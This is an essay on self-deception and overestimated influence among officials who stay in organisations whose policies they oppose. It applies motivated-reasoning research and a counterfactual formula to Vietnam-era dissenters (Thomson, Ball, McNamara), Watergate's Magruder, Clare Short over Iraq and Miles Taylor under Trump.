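# Self-deception and overestimated influence among insiders who stay

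## What does self-deception about staying mean?

People often keep working for a government or company despite objecting to an important part of what it does. Such people are insiders in the sense used here, and they have included officials in wartime governments and researchers at companies building AI systems that they consider dangerous. Insiders usually explain staying by saying, roughly, that they disagree but can do more good inside than outside.

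Insiders who believe that staying gives them influence are sometimes right. The belief is also convenient, since it lets them keep both their career and a clear conscience. That does not make it false, but it is a reason to ask where the belief came from and what evidence would count against it.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for the choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes how people respond when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change the organisation by speaking up, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes members put off leaving and so gives voice time to work.

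Exit can weaken voice. When the parents who complain most about a public school move their children to private ones, the officials lose their sharpest critics and may welcome the quiet. Hirschman later called this relation "hydraulic" because pressure that escapes through exit can no longer drive voice. This is a serious argument for staying. But the possibility of exit also gives voice some of its force, because a manager who knows that a critic will never leave can listen politely and change nothing. An insider can use Hirschman's framework to identify these opposing effects, but not to work out how much weight to give each. He offered no formal model of how they combine, and critics have long faulted the framework for that.

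Insiders who stay also don't necessarily speak up, and those who leave don't necessarily protest. An insider can stay and keep quiet now in order to have influence later. James Thomson, a former White House aide, called this habit the effectiveness trap. Others leave quietly. James Mattis, Donald Trump's first defence secretary, disagreed profoundly with the president's foreign policy and resigned in late 2018, but did not criticise Trump in public until June 2020, as Public Books' *Listen Closely* recounts.

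### Sound judgement, honest mistake, self-deception

An official in a trade ministry might oppose its arms exports and believe that her presence keeps them lower. If the ministry refuses a far larger share of the export licences she reviews than of comparable ones her colleagues review, she has decent evidence for her belief. It is then a sound judgement, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

Suppose instead that the minister's staff flatter her by saying that her memos settled two cases, when the minister never opened them. She has no reason to doubt the staff, so her false belief is an honest mistake.

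Now suppose she has the licensing figures, and they show that the ministry approves the licences she fights just as often as comparable ones that nobody fights. She would hate to think that her work makes no difference, so she decides that the figures miss its real effect. This is self-deception, which means holding a belief against the available evidence because one wants it to be true. Van Leeuwen (2013) writes in *Self-Deception* that calling someone self-deceived implies that the false belief does not come just from stupidity or lack of information. His example is a business owner who sees the signs of failure, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan.

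In all three versions the official would sincerely say the same thing about her job, so her sincerity can't distinguish them. Neither can the size of her error, since people can be badly wrong without any wish being involved. In *Real Self-Deception*, the philosopher Mele (1998) lists several "cold" sources of bias, which don't require a wish. People remember vivid information better than dull information. They judge how common or important something is by how easily examples come to mind, and when they test a hypothesis they look more for cases that confirm it. An official remembers the meeting where she spoke up and the minister hesitated, but has no memory of the meeting she wasn't invited to. That alone could lead her to overrate her influence, though Mele adds that a wish can trigger the same mechanisms.

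### How a wish gets into a belief

The psychologist Kunda (1990) gave what became the standard account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by a standard that depends on which conclusion the person would welcome. Kunda contrasted accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, with directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Someone with a directional goal still tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draws the conclusion only if she succeeds. But she searches her memory for supporting evidence and does not notice that she would have recalled different things if she had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda called the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from earlier work.

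Experiments by Kunda and her colleagues Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong found evidence of some of this searching. They led some participants to think that introversion was desirable and others to think the same of extraversion. Those led to favour introversion recalled more of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled it faster. Yet people who had been extraverts at the start still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. Wanting a trait shifted people's beliefs about themselves, but in Kunda's words, people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". An official whom the minister has overruled fifty times will not conclude that she runs the ministry, but she may well move from believing she has "almost no influence" to believing she has "some", and that can be enough to keep her in the job.

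Mele finds an earlier experiment by Kunda especially persuasive. In the experiment, 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the evidence less convincing than women who drank little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy caffeine drinkers were if anything slightly more convinced than light ones. In a further study, where the reported danger was modest, the gap among the women disappeared. Since heavy and light caffeine drinkers had read the same text, the threat itself probably made the women who drank a lot sceptical.

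Kunda also drew on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. Researchers had come to think that this discomfort arises when someone freely chooses an act with foreseeable bad consequences, which threatens their image of themselves as decent and sensible. An insider who could resign but stays fits that description fairly well. The experiments make the mechanism plausible for insiders, but they didn't measure it in them. They studied acts such as praising a dull task, and they predate the large replication projects of the 2010s.

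An older objection, raised by critics in the 1970s, is that apparently self-serving conclusions might follow from what people already believed, without any influence from what they wished were true. An official who has won arguments all her life may read an ambiguous outcome as another win because she expects to win. Kunda thought that the evidence as a whole answered the critics, and the caffeine study does make their explanation harder to sustain. In a single biography, though, it is often impossible to rule out. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) is a review organized around three questions about the theory that researchers have yet to settle.

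### Must self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves?

Philosophers disagree about how much has to happen in a person's mind to count as self-deception. The traditional model is based on ordinary lying, so I deceive myself by knowing the truth and deliberately making myself believe the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that follow from this model. I would have to believe something and its opposite at once, and I would have to fall for a trick while knowing I was playing it.

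Intentionalists, who hold that self-deception is intentional, avoid the paradox by dividing the person, either over time or within the mind. For example, an official might destroy the records of her own illegal acts, plant false diary entries, forget having done so, and believe the diary a year later. Donald Davidson, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, supposed that a self-deceiver's mind is "not wholly integrated", so it can hold two contradictory beliefs as long as they are kept apart.

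Mele drops the intention altogether. On his account a person deceives herself in acquiring a belief if four things hold:

1. The belief is false.
2. She treats the relevant evidence in a way that her motives bias.
3. That treatment causes the belief, in the normal way and not by some freak route.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Mele allows, for example, that someone can deceive herself by gathering evidence so selectively that the evidence she ends up with does favour the false belief. Because the first condition requires the belief to be false, an insider who happens to be right about her influence is not self-deceived about it, however biased her reasoning.

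Mele also describes four ways in which a desire can lead to self-deception, and each has a counterpart in the ministry. The official may discount a rejected memo because the minister "was not ready for it" (negative misinterpretation). She may take his refusal to see her as proof that he fears her arguments (positive misinterpretation). She may dwell on the one licence he refused. Or she may ask a friendly colleague how her memo was received and never ask for the licensing statistics. She can do all of this without consciously deciding to mislead herself.

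The main objection, from Bermúdez (2017) in *Self-deception and Selectivity*, is that a desire alone cannot explain why bias sets in on one occasion and not on another, since people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. Bermúdez concludes that there must also be an intention to acquire the belief. Mele and others answer that people demand less evidence for a belief when being wrong about it would do them little harm. If the official wrongly concludes that she is useless, she gives up her career for nothing and may be replaced by someone worse, whereas if she wrongly concludes that she matters, most of the harm falls on strangers abroad. One would therefore expect her to accept weak evidence of her own influence, and to become stricter if a public mistake would ruin her reputation.

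The reply does not explain every case, but the rival view has the same gap, since it still has to explain why the intention forms on some occasions and not others. Bermúdez answers that intentions can come from how people frame their situation, without conscious deliberation. A husband may see believing in his wife as an act of trust and loyalty, and believe in her for that reason. An insider might likewise treat faith in her own usefulness as part of being a loyal public servant. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, takes a position in between, arguing that self-deceivers bring about their false beliefs through intentional actions but do not intend to deceive themselves.

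Critics of Mele also point out that self-deceivers often behave as if part of them knew better. The student who says that her course is going well will not open her teacher's emails. Mele answers that a suspicion is enough to explain this. An insider who believes that she makes a difference can still keep a resignation letter in a drawer because she thinks there is a fair chance that she does not. In 2012 Mele added such a suspicion to his conditions for self-deception, and also required that the self-deceiver mistake her biased thinking for careful reasoning. An official who cheerfully admits that she avoids the statistics because they might force her to quit does not meet the second condition. The philosopher Richard Holton would call her wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived.

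Mele's weaker standard is easier to apply to real insiders. Memoirs and interviews can show what evidence a person had and how she treated it, but they seldom reveal a hidden intention to deceive herself. If Mele is right, there is often no such intention.

### What the insider would have to be right about

"I do more good here" is a claim about counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the insider not been there. A formula makes its parts visible. Let N be the net effect of staying:

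N = Σ (p − q) × v − h − l

The sum runs over the disputed decisions d. For each one, p is the chance of the better outcome with the insider present, q is the chance without her, and v is the value at stake. The formula then subtracts h, the harm her work adds beyond what a replacement's would, and l, the credibility she lends the organisation by staying. If a replacement would do more harm, h is negative and counts in favour of staying.

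Suppose the official faces ten disputed licences, each of value 1, and the ministry would refuse any given one with probability 0.06 without her and 0.10 with her. Leaving h and l aside, she changes 10 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.4 decisions on average. If she believes p is 0.30, she credits herself with changing 10 × (0.30 − 0.06) = 2.4. Her estimate of p is three times the true value, but her estimate of her influence is six times the true value, because the same q is subtracted from both the true p and her estimate of it.

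Errors of this kind can make staying seem to do more good than harm when the opposite is true. If h and l add up to 0.8, the true net effect of her staying is −0.4, but she estimates it at +1.6.

She can also misjudge q while getting p exactly right. With p at 0.10, she will see, on average, one refusal in ten. If she credits herself with every refusal, she is treating q as zero, and her estimate is 1.0 when the true value is 0.4. Kunda reports that people tend to take credit for their successes, and later experiments on overclaimed credit are relevant to how strong this tendency is.

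She can eventually correct a mistaken estimate of p from her own record. If she believes p is 0.30 and the ministry refuses only three licences out of thirty, she ought to notice. She can't learn q this way, because she was present for every decision in the record and none of them can be rerun without her. Even an insider with no influence, for whom p and q are both 0.06, has about a 46 per cent chance of seeing at least one refusal in ten decisions, if the decisions are independent, and she can sincerely remember that refusal as her doing. If Kunda is right that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, an insider has the most room to deceive herself about q.

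She can still estimate it by looking at how often the ministry refused such licences before she arrived or while she was on leave, or at what a similar ministry does without anyone like her. These comparisons are imperfect because ministers and wars change as well as staff. If she is deciding whether to resign, q also has to include any effects of the resignation itself, which may be nothing if she leaves quietly and considerable if she explains why.

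## What did the doubters inside the Vietnam administrations learn?

During the 1960s, Presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson took the United States from a limited commitment in South Vietnam into a major war against communist guerrillas and North Vietnam. Some officials who worked on the war thought it would fail but stayed in their jobs. Three of them left accounts of why they stayed: James Thomson, a junior East Asia specialist; George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department; and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. The three men disagree about what a doubter could achieve by staying.

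### Thomson's explanation

Thomson worked at the State Department from 1961 and later on the National Security Council staff at the White House. In 1966 he left to teach history at Harvard. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he argues that there were doubters inside the government all along as the war grew, but that their colleagues neutralised them, mostly by being nice to them.

Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters, in which objectors are welcomed and regularly heard without changing the decision. The doubter wants to stay in his job, and the colleagues who disagree with him want a clear conscience, so they make him feel accepted. Thomson's senior employer at the White House called him his "favorite dove", which gave Thomson a "considerable sense of dignity and acceptance". Johnson is said to have greeted his aide Bill Moyers at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".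 Thomson's main example was Ball, whose colleagues occasionally asked him to speak against the war and then carried on with it.

Nobody has to be insincere for this to work. The hearing is real, and the dissenter can easily take it as evidence of influence when it is only evidence of access. (Psychologists have since run experiments on how people react to being heard without effect.)

The effectiveness trap affects officials who have not yet spoken up. Thomson described "effectiveness" as an official's most important asset, a mixture of training, style and connections, and said the most ominous whisper about a colleague was that he was beginning to lose it. To preserve it, officials gave way on the current issue so that they would have influence on a later one. The same reasoning kept them from resigning, especially since American officials have no seat in parliament to return to.

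This reasoning has some merit, since someone who fights every decision probably will stop getting invitations to meetings. But the argument for waiting is just as good the tenth time as the first, and an official who keeps saving his influence never finds out how much he has.

Meanwhile, the government used the doubters to calm the war's critics, because superiors thought that having doubts made them the best people for the job. One of Thomson's senior colleagues had worked on Indochina since 1954 and doubted the war, yet he spent three quarters of his time on public relations, drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of angry Quakers and clergymen. Thomson himself regularly received visitors from the Women's Strike for Peace, and had orders to keep such people "off the backs of busy policy-makers".

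In September 1965 he had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to put a question mark after the title, and lost. He described the fight as a gesture toward his conscience, which seems right, since a question mark would hardly have changed the war. In the formula for the net effect of staying, preparing the pamphlet belongs under *l*, the credibility that an insider lends the organisation. Insiders can easily leave such work out of the sum because it feels to them like contact with their own side.

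Finally, the doubters hoped that the war would soon end by itself. In January 1965 Thomson told one of the highest officials in the administration that he was worried about plans to bomb the North. The official assured him that a neutralist government would come to power in Saigon first and politely ask the Americans to leave. The bombing began the next month. After that, Thomson and others sustained themselves with the thought that there would be a peace conference within six months, because "It simply can't go on." Anyone who believes this has little reason to give up his career over the war, and he can make the same forecast again when the six months are up.

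Thomson admitted that he had shared in the wishful thinking, which makes him a better witness than someone who blames only his superiors. But he was observing Ball from below and guessing at what Ball felt: "Ball felt good, I assume". He also conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. That leaves open the question that matters most to an insider, which is whether staying does any good. Ball's presence could have done some good even if domestication succeeded completely as a way of managing him.

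### Ball's side

Ball had opposed the war longer than almost anyone. In November 1961 he warned Kennedy that sending troops might put 300,000 Americans in Vietnam within five years. Ball recalled in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH (1981) that Kennedy told him he was "crazier than hell". Ball then dropped the subject. By the end of 1965 the United States had almost 200,000 troops in Vietnam.

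Two earlier jobs had shaped his view. As a lawyer he had worked for the French government while France was losing its own war in Indochina, and he had helped direct an official study of Allied bombing in the Second World War. He argued that Vietnam was marginal to the United States and vital to North Vietnam, and that the South had no real government to defend. He also argued that bombing would not break the North's will and that each escalation would create pressure for the next.

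Ball put all this into a memorandum of about 75 pages, dated 5 October 1964, which he dictated at home in the early hours of the morning because he could not use his staff. It went to McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *George Ball -- Interview I* (1971), Ball recalled that McNamara treated it "like a poisonous snake" and was appalled that anyone would put such things on paper.

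Ball did not send it to Johnson, who was in the middle of an election campaign. Moyers took it to the president only in January 1965. The delay may have mattered a good deal. Thomson thought that the planning around the election was the last and most important chance to get out, and that Johnson missed it partly because all his trusted advisers came to favor bombing. During those months, three men had the fullest case against the war, and all of them disagreed with it. Ball told WGBH that they would have shown it to Johnson if he had asked them to. Ball had a sensible reason for waiting, but so does everyone in the effectiveness trap, and he seems to have fallen into it even though he was the most outspoken dissenter in the government.

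By Ball's account, once Johnson had the memorandum, he read it twice and called a long meeting, where he challenged Ball on particular pages from memory. Ball then wrote to him every few weeks. But when the bombing started in February 1965, after an attack on Americans at Pleiku, Ball thought that opposing it outright would fail. He argued only for waiting until the Soviet premier had left Hanoi, and lost that argument too.

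The largest decision came in July 1965, when McNamara proposed a huge increase in ground troops. Ball's memorandum of 1 July, which DocsTeach reproduces in part, told Johnson that "No one can assure you that we can beat the Viet Cong". That evening McGeorge Bundy wrote a note to prepare Johnson for the next day's meeting. *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, by Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, quotes the note's advice that Johnson would want to "listen hard" to Ball "and then reject his proposal".

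This is about as good as evidence for domestication gets, because Bundy wrote it at the time, for one reader, with no thought of answering Thomson. But it does not show that Johnson listened in the same spirit, and the U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* for 21 July suggest that he may not have. Johnson asked whether anyone opposed McNamara's plan. Ball foresaw "a perilous voyage" but added that "if the decision is to go ahead, I'm committed." When Johnson asked for an alternative, Ball said that he had already had his day in court. Johnson pushed for more and set aside the afternoon for Ball to make his case. Ball told him that the United States could not win and should let the Saigon government ask it to leave. Johnson told McNamara and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to think seriously about whether Westerners could win a jungle war. Then Bundy, Rusk and Henry Cabot Lodge, who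 was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, spoke against Ball, and the build-up went ahead.

Some historians, including Ball's biographer James Bill, conclude that Johnson took the warnings seriously, according to a review from History Cooperative. In an interview for the LBJ Presidential Library (1969), McGeorge Bundy said that if Johnson had sided with Ball in 1965, the decision would have stuck. If Bill and Bundy are right, Ball had a real chance of changing the outcome, and staying that summer was a reasonable gamble even though it failed.

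When WGBH asked Ball whether he had become the house dissenter, he denied it, explaining that Johnson called him the "devil's advocate" as a protective device, so that if word of his objections got out, they would look like a routine exercise. Ball clearly meant his objections, which got him up at three in the morning. But he concedes much of Thomson's point, because the label let the administration keep a serious opponent of the war while telling outsiders that it had none.

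Ball claimed only a modest effect: "I think I did slow down the escalation. I didn't stop it." He said in the 1971 interview that two or three times Johnson had agreed with him and refused a proposal, but the government had gone ahead with it a couple of weeks later. His memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), also describes a clearer success. In late summer 1964 Johnson approved a plan to send destroyers back into the Gulf of Tonkin, where their crews had reported attacks. Ball told him it would look as if he were using American sailors as decoys, and Johnson changed his mind.

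The president's reversal on the destroyers is decent evidence of Ball's influence, because he had already made his decision. The delays are weaker evidence, because Ball also insisted that the push to escalate never came from Johnson, who had to be dragged along "kicking and screaming". A president that reluctant might have hesitated for a couple of weeks without Ball.

Ball gave another reason for staying: if he had not been there, "nobody would have been raising any restraint". This is probably close to the truth, at least in 1965, but it is a claim about which arguments Johnson would have heard, and we can infer little from it about what Johnson would have done. Ball also said in 1971 that he would probably have quit if he had been excluded from meetings. That is a poor test for a domesticated dissenter to use, because it measures access, which his colleagues were happy to give him.

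Ball's decision to stay also had drawbacks. In August 1964 he spent a lot of time lobbying the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to pass the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave Johnson authority to use force in Southeast Asia. In 1981 Ball said that its passage had "deeply alarmed" him because it let the president do anything he wanted. If Ball had refused to lobby for it, someone else would have done so, though perhaps less effectively, because Ball was Johnson's usual envoy to the committee's chairman, William Fulbright.

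Ball left in September 1966, discouraged. The journalist Walter Lippmann urged him to protest publicly, but he declined. He thought his resignation would have been "a one-day wonder", since the White House would have said that it was about to fire him. In 1982 the reviewer for The New York Review of Books admired Ball's memoir but wrote that this line "rings absolutely false". The reviewer also complained that Ball was perceptive about how meetings turn but had not looked hard at the effect of his own dissent or of his later silence. It is hard to say who was right about the resignation. Ball's estimate was the more comfortable one for him, because it meant that he had given up nothing by keeping quiet.

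### McNamara's doubts

McNamara is a less obvious case because he ran the war that Ball was arguing against, but he came to doubt it too, and stayed until 1968. In his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, he wrote that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong".

It is hard to say when McNamara lost faith in the war. He said in a radio interview, in The Christian Science Monitor's *The Lessons of Vietnam*, that he told Johnson in December 1965 that he did not think it could be won militarily. According to C-SPAN's *In Retrospect* (1995), he saw the war as a failure as early as 1966. A speaker in Carnegie Council's *Lessons in Disaster* (2009) put his loss of faith at 1967. The dates differ partly because they refer to different doubts. McNamara himself distinguished between giving up on a military victory and giving up on a political one. In a recorded call with Johnson on 2 July 1965,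 he was still recommending more troops and described a request for 44 battalions as "pretty close to the minimum requirement".

Inside the government, McNamara acted on his doubts. He commissioned the study that became the Pentagon Papers to leave a record of the mistakes that had led to the war. In 1967 he wrote two dissenting memoranda, which the administration brushed aside, as Hoffmann (1995) noted in *Robert S. McNamara's In Retrospect*. Ball, who had no reason to flatter him on this subject, thought McNamara had also resisted enormous military pressure to escalate further. So McNamara too could see himself as a restraint. In public, he kept saying the war was going well and cited misleading statistics, according to Philip and William Taubman's biography, as reviewed in Publishers Weekly's *McNamara at War*.

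Johnson then sent McNamara to run the World Bank, where he refused to discuss the war. The History Cooperative reviewer noticed that his defence of his conduct in office resembled Ball's, since both men cited loyalty and the chance to go on influencing Johnson. The second reason no longer applied once McNamara left the Pentagon, and certainly not after Johnson left office in January 1969. The war and McNamara's silence both continued for years after that. Of the two reasons, only loyalty could justify that later silence. Peter Osnos, who later published *LBJ and McNamara*, argued that McNamara had been "doing his duty to the presidency as he saw it", but the book's reviewer in Publishers Weekly found this excuse unconvincing.

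Most of the reaction in 1995 was harsh. *New York Times* editor Howell Raines dismissed the book as "prime-time apology and stale tears, three decades late," as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. On the military side, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Confessions of Robert S. McNamara* (1995) accused him of duplicity. McNamara had some defenders. Project Syndicate's *Remembering Robert McNamara* accepted much of the criticism but asked how many public figures of his importance had ever expressed regret for anything.

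McNamara partly blamed the government's mistakes on a shortage of experts on Asia. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Robert McNamara Faces History and Himself on Vietnam*, asked how amateurs such as the poet Robert Lowell had then managed to get the war right by 1965. If they could, a lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the mistakes, and motivated reasoning becomes more plausible. But this applies best to the early McNamara. By 1967 he had apparently reached the unwelcome conclusion and was concealing it from the public. If he was still deceiving himself, it was more likely about how much good he could do by staying.

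### What memoirs can prove

All three men told their stories after the war had gone badly, when early doubts reflected well on a former official. Hindsight affects what they remember as well as how they judge it. Ball said in 1971 that his telephone records from the spring of 1965 showed he had spent no more than a tenth of his time on Vietnam, and he could not remember that year's May bombing pause well enough to say what part he had played.

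Even the origin of Ball's most famous memorandum is uncertain. Ball described it as his own initiative. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the document reports that William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother, remembered Johnson asking Ball for it at a meeting on 3 October 1964, but the editors found no record of such a meeting. The difference matters to Thomson's argument because, if Johnson asked for the paper, Ball may have had an official role as a critic from the start, rather than being a rebel whom his colleagues later tamed.

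Authors also choose what to quote. The 1982 reviewer pointed out that Ball gives hundreds of words to his own dissent and then quickly sums up the argument he was answering. Ball was right about a great deal, but not everything. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* warned in early 1966 that sustained bombing would "more than likely lead us into war with Red China", which did not happen. Officials had at least some reason to discount his warnings, and readers of his memoir can easily forget this because he was right about the war.

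Insiders who write about their own decisions also have reputations to protect. McNamara said that he told Johnson in 1965 that the war could not be won militarily, while Osnos, according to the *Publishers Weekly* review, defends him for not telling Johnson that it was unwinnable. Both accounts may be true if McNamara ruled out a military victory but not a political one, or one of them may be wrong. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, a former Johnson aide is unusually frank about his own bias, calling his opinion "suspect" because he took part and was fond of the president. He rejects the idea that Johnson was controlled in 1965 by the advisers he had inherited, whereas Ball had stressed how much they intimidated Johnson. If the aide is right, winning those advisers over might have changed less than Ball hoped.

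Memoranda, meeting notes and recordings from the time show what Ball argued in July 1965, and that Bundy had advised Johnson to reject it before the meeting began. They cannot show what Johnson would have done that month if Ball had resigned in the spring. Thomson thought things might have got worse faster, and Ball thought he had slowed them down. Both were well placed to describe what happened, but neither had seen the same decisions made without Ball.

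## Do later government memoirs show the same pattern?

Three later cases partly repeat the Vietnam pattern. Thomson described officials who stayed to do good, saved their influence for later and ended up helping a policy they opposed. Jeb Magruder, who took part in approving the Watergate burglary, stayed more out of loyalty and ambition than in hope of restraining his superiors. Clare Short stayed in the British cabinet through the invasion of Iraq in return for definite promises, and left when she thought the prime minister had broken them. Miles Taylor comes closest to the pattern. He announced that officials like him were holding Donald Trump back, and later said he had been wrong.

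### Magruder and the shrinking plan

Magruder was deputy director of Richard Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign under John Mitchell, who left his post as attorney general to run it. On 27 January G. Gordon Liddy, who gathered intelligence for the campaign, presented a plan costing about $1 million to Magruder, Mitchell and the White House lawyer John Dean. It included break-ins, kidnapping squads and a yacht where call girls would compromise Democratic politicians. "I think all three of us were appalled," Magruder testified, according to the transcript in WPA Film Library's *Watergate Hearings* (1973). Mitchell rejected the plan, and a week later he rejected a $500,000 version. By Magruder's account, Mitchell approved a $250,000 version on 30 March. It still included bugging the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, where police caught five burglars in June.

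By then the price had fallen by three quarters, which made the plan look moderate. Cialdini's *Influence*, a book on the psychology of persuasion, quotes Magruder recalling that the group was "reluctant to send him away with nothing". Magruder thought they might have refused at once if Liddy had begun by proposing only to burgle and wiretap the office of the Democrats' chairman.

Cialdini also describes an experiment in which people bargained over a sum of money with an opponent who was secretly working for the experimenters. Some opponents stuck to an extreme demand, some stuck to a moderate one, and others started with the extreme demand and gradually lowered it to the moderate one. People whose opponent lowered his demand gave away the most money on average, yet they were the most satisfied with the deal and felt the most responsible for it. They believed they had persuaded the opponent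 to lower his demand, when he was following a script.

An insider who gets a bad plan cut back can make the same mistake. If the planner deliberately asked for too much and would have settled for the smaller plan anyway, then q, the chance of the better outcome without her, was already close to one. She changed almost nothing, but she can overestimate her influence because she compares the smaller plan with the original.

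It is hard to say how much of this happened in Mitchell's case, because the story depends heavily on Magruder's account. The Summer Daily's *Mitchell continues to contradict Magruder* (1973) reports that Mitchell said he had flatly rejected the third plan too, and that Fred LaRue, an aide at the meeting, denied having approved it. Three decades later, when Magruder claimed to have heard Nixon himself order the burglary, LaRue called him "a congenital liar", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Jeb Magruder, Nixon aide jailed for Watergate, dies at 79*. Magruder also faced ordinary pressure from above. He testified that Charles Colson, a White House aide, had urged him to approve Liddy's plan.

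Magruder's account of his own part is unflattering. In WPA Film Library's *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities, June 14, 1973* (1973), he says he told the others that the plan was illegal and might not work. When Senator Howard Baker asked what it would have taken to decide against it, Magruder said not very much: "I think any of us could have had that plan cancelled." He had held back partly because he disliked Liddy and worried about letting that sway the decision. If he was right, he had real influence and hardly used it, which is the opposite of the mistake that Vietnam's doubters risked.

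Magruder also explained why breaking the law had stopped bothering him. His old ethics teacher, the chaplain William Sloane Coffin, had urged students to burn their draft cards in protest at the Vietnam War. Magruder said that after watching protesters break the law for their cause, he and his colleagues became "somewhat inured" to breaking it for their own, though he told the senators that this was wrong. Coffin replied, in Christianity Today's *Somewhat Inured* (1973), that the protesters had acted in the open and Magruder's group "behind closed doors". That distinction is useful to anyone in Magruder's position, because a person who needs to keep an act secret usually has some idea of what is wrong with it.

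In his memoir, *An American Life* (1974), Magruder blames "a combination of ambition, loyalty, and partisan passion". He writes that he and the others could have objected or resigned, but "we convinced ourselves that wrong was right" (reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Jeb Stuart Magruder*). Reviewers doubted how much he had changed. Time's *Boy Scout Without a Compass* found that his regrets about the break-in were mostly tactical. For example, he wished that Liddy had put a middleman between himself and the burglars. Kirkus Reviews (1974) noted that his harshest words were for Hugh Sloan, a colleague who refused to join the cover-up, and that he attributed Sloan's refusal to resentment and disloyalty. Magruder would probably have been kinder to Sloan if he had fully understood where his own loyalty had led him.

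### Short, Cook and the price of staying

In March 2003 Clare Short, Britain's international development secretary, called Tony Blair's handling of Iraq "reckless" and warned that she would quit if Britain went to war without a new United Nations resolution, according to The Independent's *Clare Short says she'll stay*. No resolution came. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary who was then leader of the House of Commons, resigned on 17 March, and Short said the next day that she was staying.

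Short told the official Iraq inquiry in 2010 that she had already booked a time for her resignation statement, according to the Birmingham Post. Blair persuaded her to stay by promising that the UN would oversee Iraq's reconstruction and that President George W. Bush would push for a Palestinian state. In her resignation speech, Short (2003) said she had also stayed because the attorney general had advised that the war was legal, and because her leaving could not have stopped it when the Conservative opposition was going to vote for it.

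Short's bargain was more careful than any in the Vietnam memoirs. She expected to lose the argument over the war, so she asked for something else, and she could check whether she got it. A peace plan for Israel and the Palestinians came out that spring, though no Palestinian state followed. On Iraq, Britain backed a draft Security Council resolution that in her view gave the UN a minor role. She resigned on 12 May, eight weeks after Cook. Ball, by comparison, stayed for more than a year after losing the argument of July 1965.

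Short didn't think she had deceived herself in believing Blair. "He just conned me," she told the inquiry, as quoted in *Short devastates Blair*, which would make her belief an honest mistake. But she had some warning. In early 2003 she wrote in her diary, which The Independent later quoted, "He seems to be listening and friendly but that is his style." On 5 March she told Blair that her department could not take a leading role in humanitarian relief without more money, and by her account the Treasury never replied to her requests. She was therefore trusting the assurances of a man she had just called reckless, about work she did not have the money to do. Still, Blair's personal assurances, apparently backed by the American president, were also evidence, and it would be unfair to treat her trust as proof of self-deception. Blackburn, in *Stop these excuses*, was less charitable and contrasted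 her with Cook, while accepting that Blair had sidelined his cabinet.

The timing weakened Short's bargain with Blair. According to the Birmingham Post, he begged her to stay because he realised how damaging it would be to lose her and Cook together. Her threat to leave was therefore strongest before the Commons voted on the war, when 139 Labour backbenchers opposed the government. After the vote the threat was much weaker, and Blair had less reason to keep his promises. Hirschman's point that the possibility of exit gives voice its force applies almost exactly, except that Short used the threat to get promises that Blair did not have to keep until after the vote.

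Estimates differ on what Clare Short could have achieved by resigning in March 2003. *A PM who plays to win*, the Irish Times' review of her memoir *An Honourable Deception?* (2004), suggests that she might plausibly have brought down the government. Cook (2003) claimed less in *Why didn't you resign with me, Clare?*, written two days after she resigned. He thought more Labour MPs might have rebelled if the two of them had left together. The government might still have won, but a narrower majority would have made it harder to claim the wholehearted consent of the Commons. Cook's estimate is easier to believe, given the Conservative votes for the government. He also said he could see why she had felt it would be a dereliction of duty to leave just before reconstruction began.

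Cook's own resignation did not stop the war either. Some backbenchers applauded his speech, and the BBC's report, *Cook's resignation speech* (2003), called the applause unprecedented, but Blair won the vote the next day.

In May 2003 Short still said that staying had been "the right thing to do", but in 2010 she said she would have resigned sooner if she had known at the time what she had since learned.

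### The officials around Trump

In September 2018 *The New York Times* published an anonymous article by Taylor, an official at the Department of Homeland Security in Trump's first administration. He claimed that he and others were working to thwart the president's "more misguided impulses", and called them "unsung heroes" and "adults in the room", phrases that Splice Today quotes. Unlike Thomson and Ball, who made their claims about restraint after leaving office, Taylor made his while he still had the job.

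He resigned in 2019 and, still anonymous, retracted the claim in his book *A Warning*. When he revealed his name in October 2020, he said the country could not rely on "well-intentioned, unelected bureaucrats" to steer Trump, who had purged most of them anyway (Common Dreams, 2020). In Salon's *Fifth-tier people* (2023), he says he was "completely, if not catastrophically wrong".

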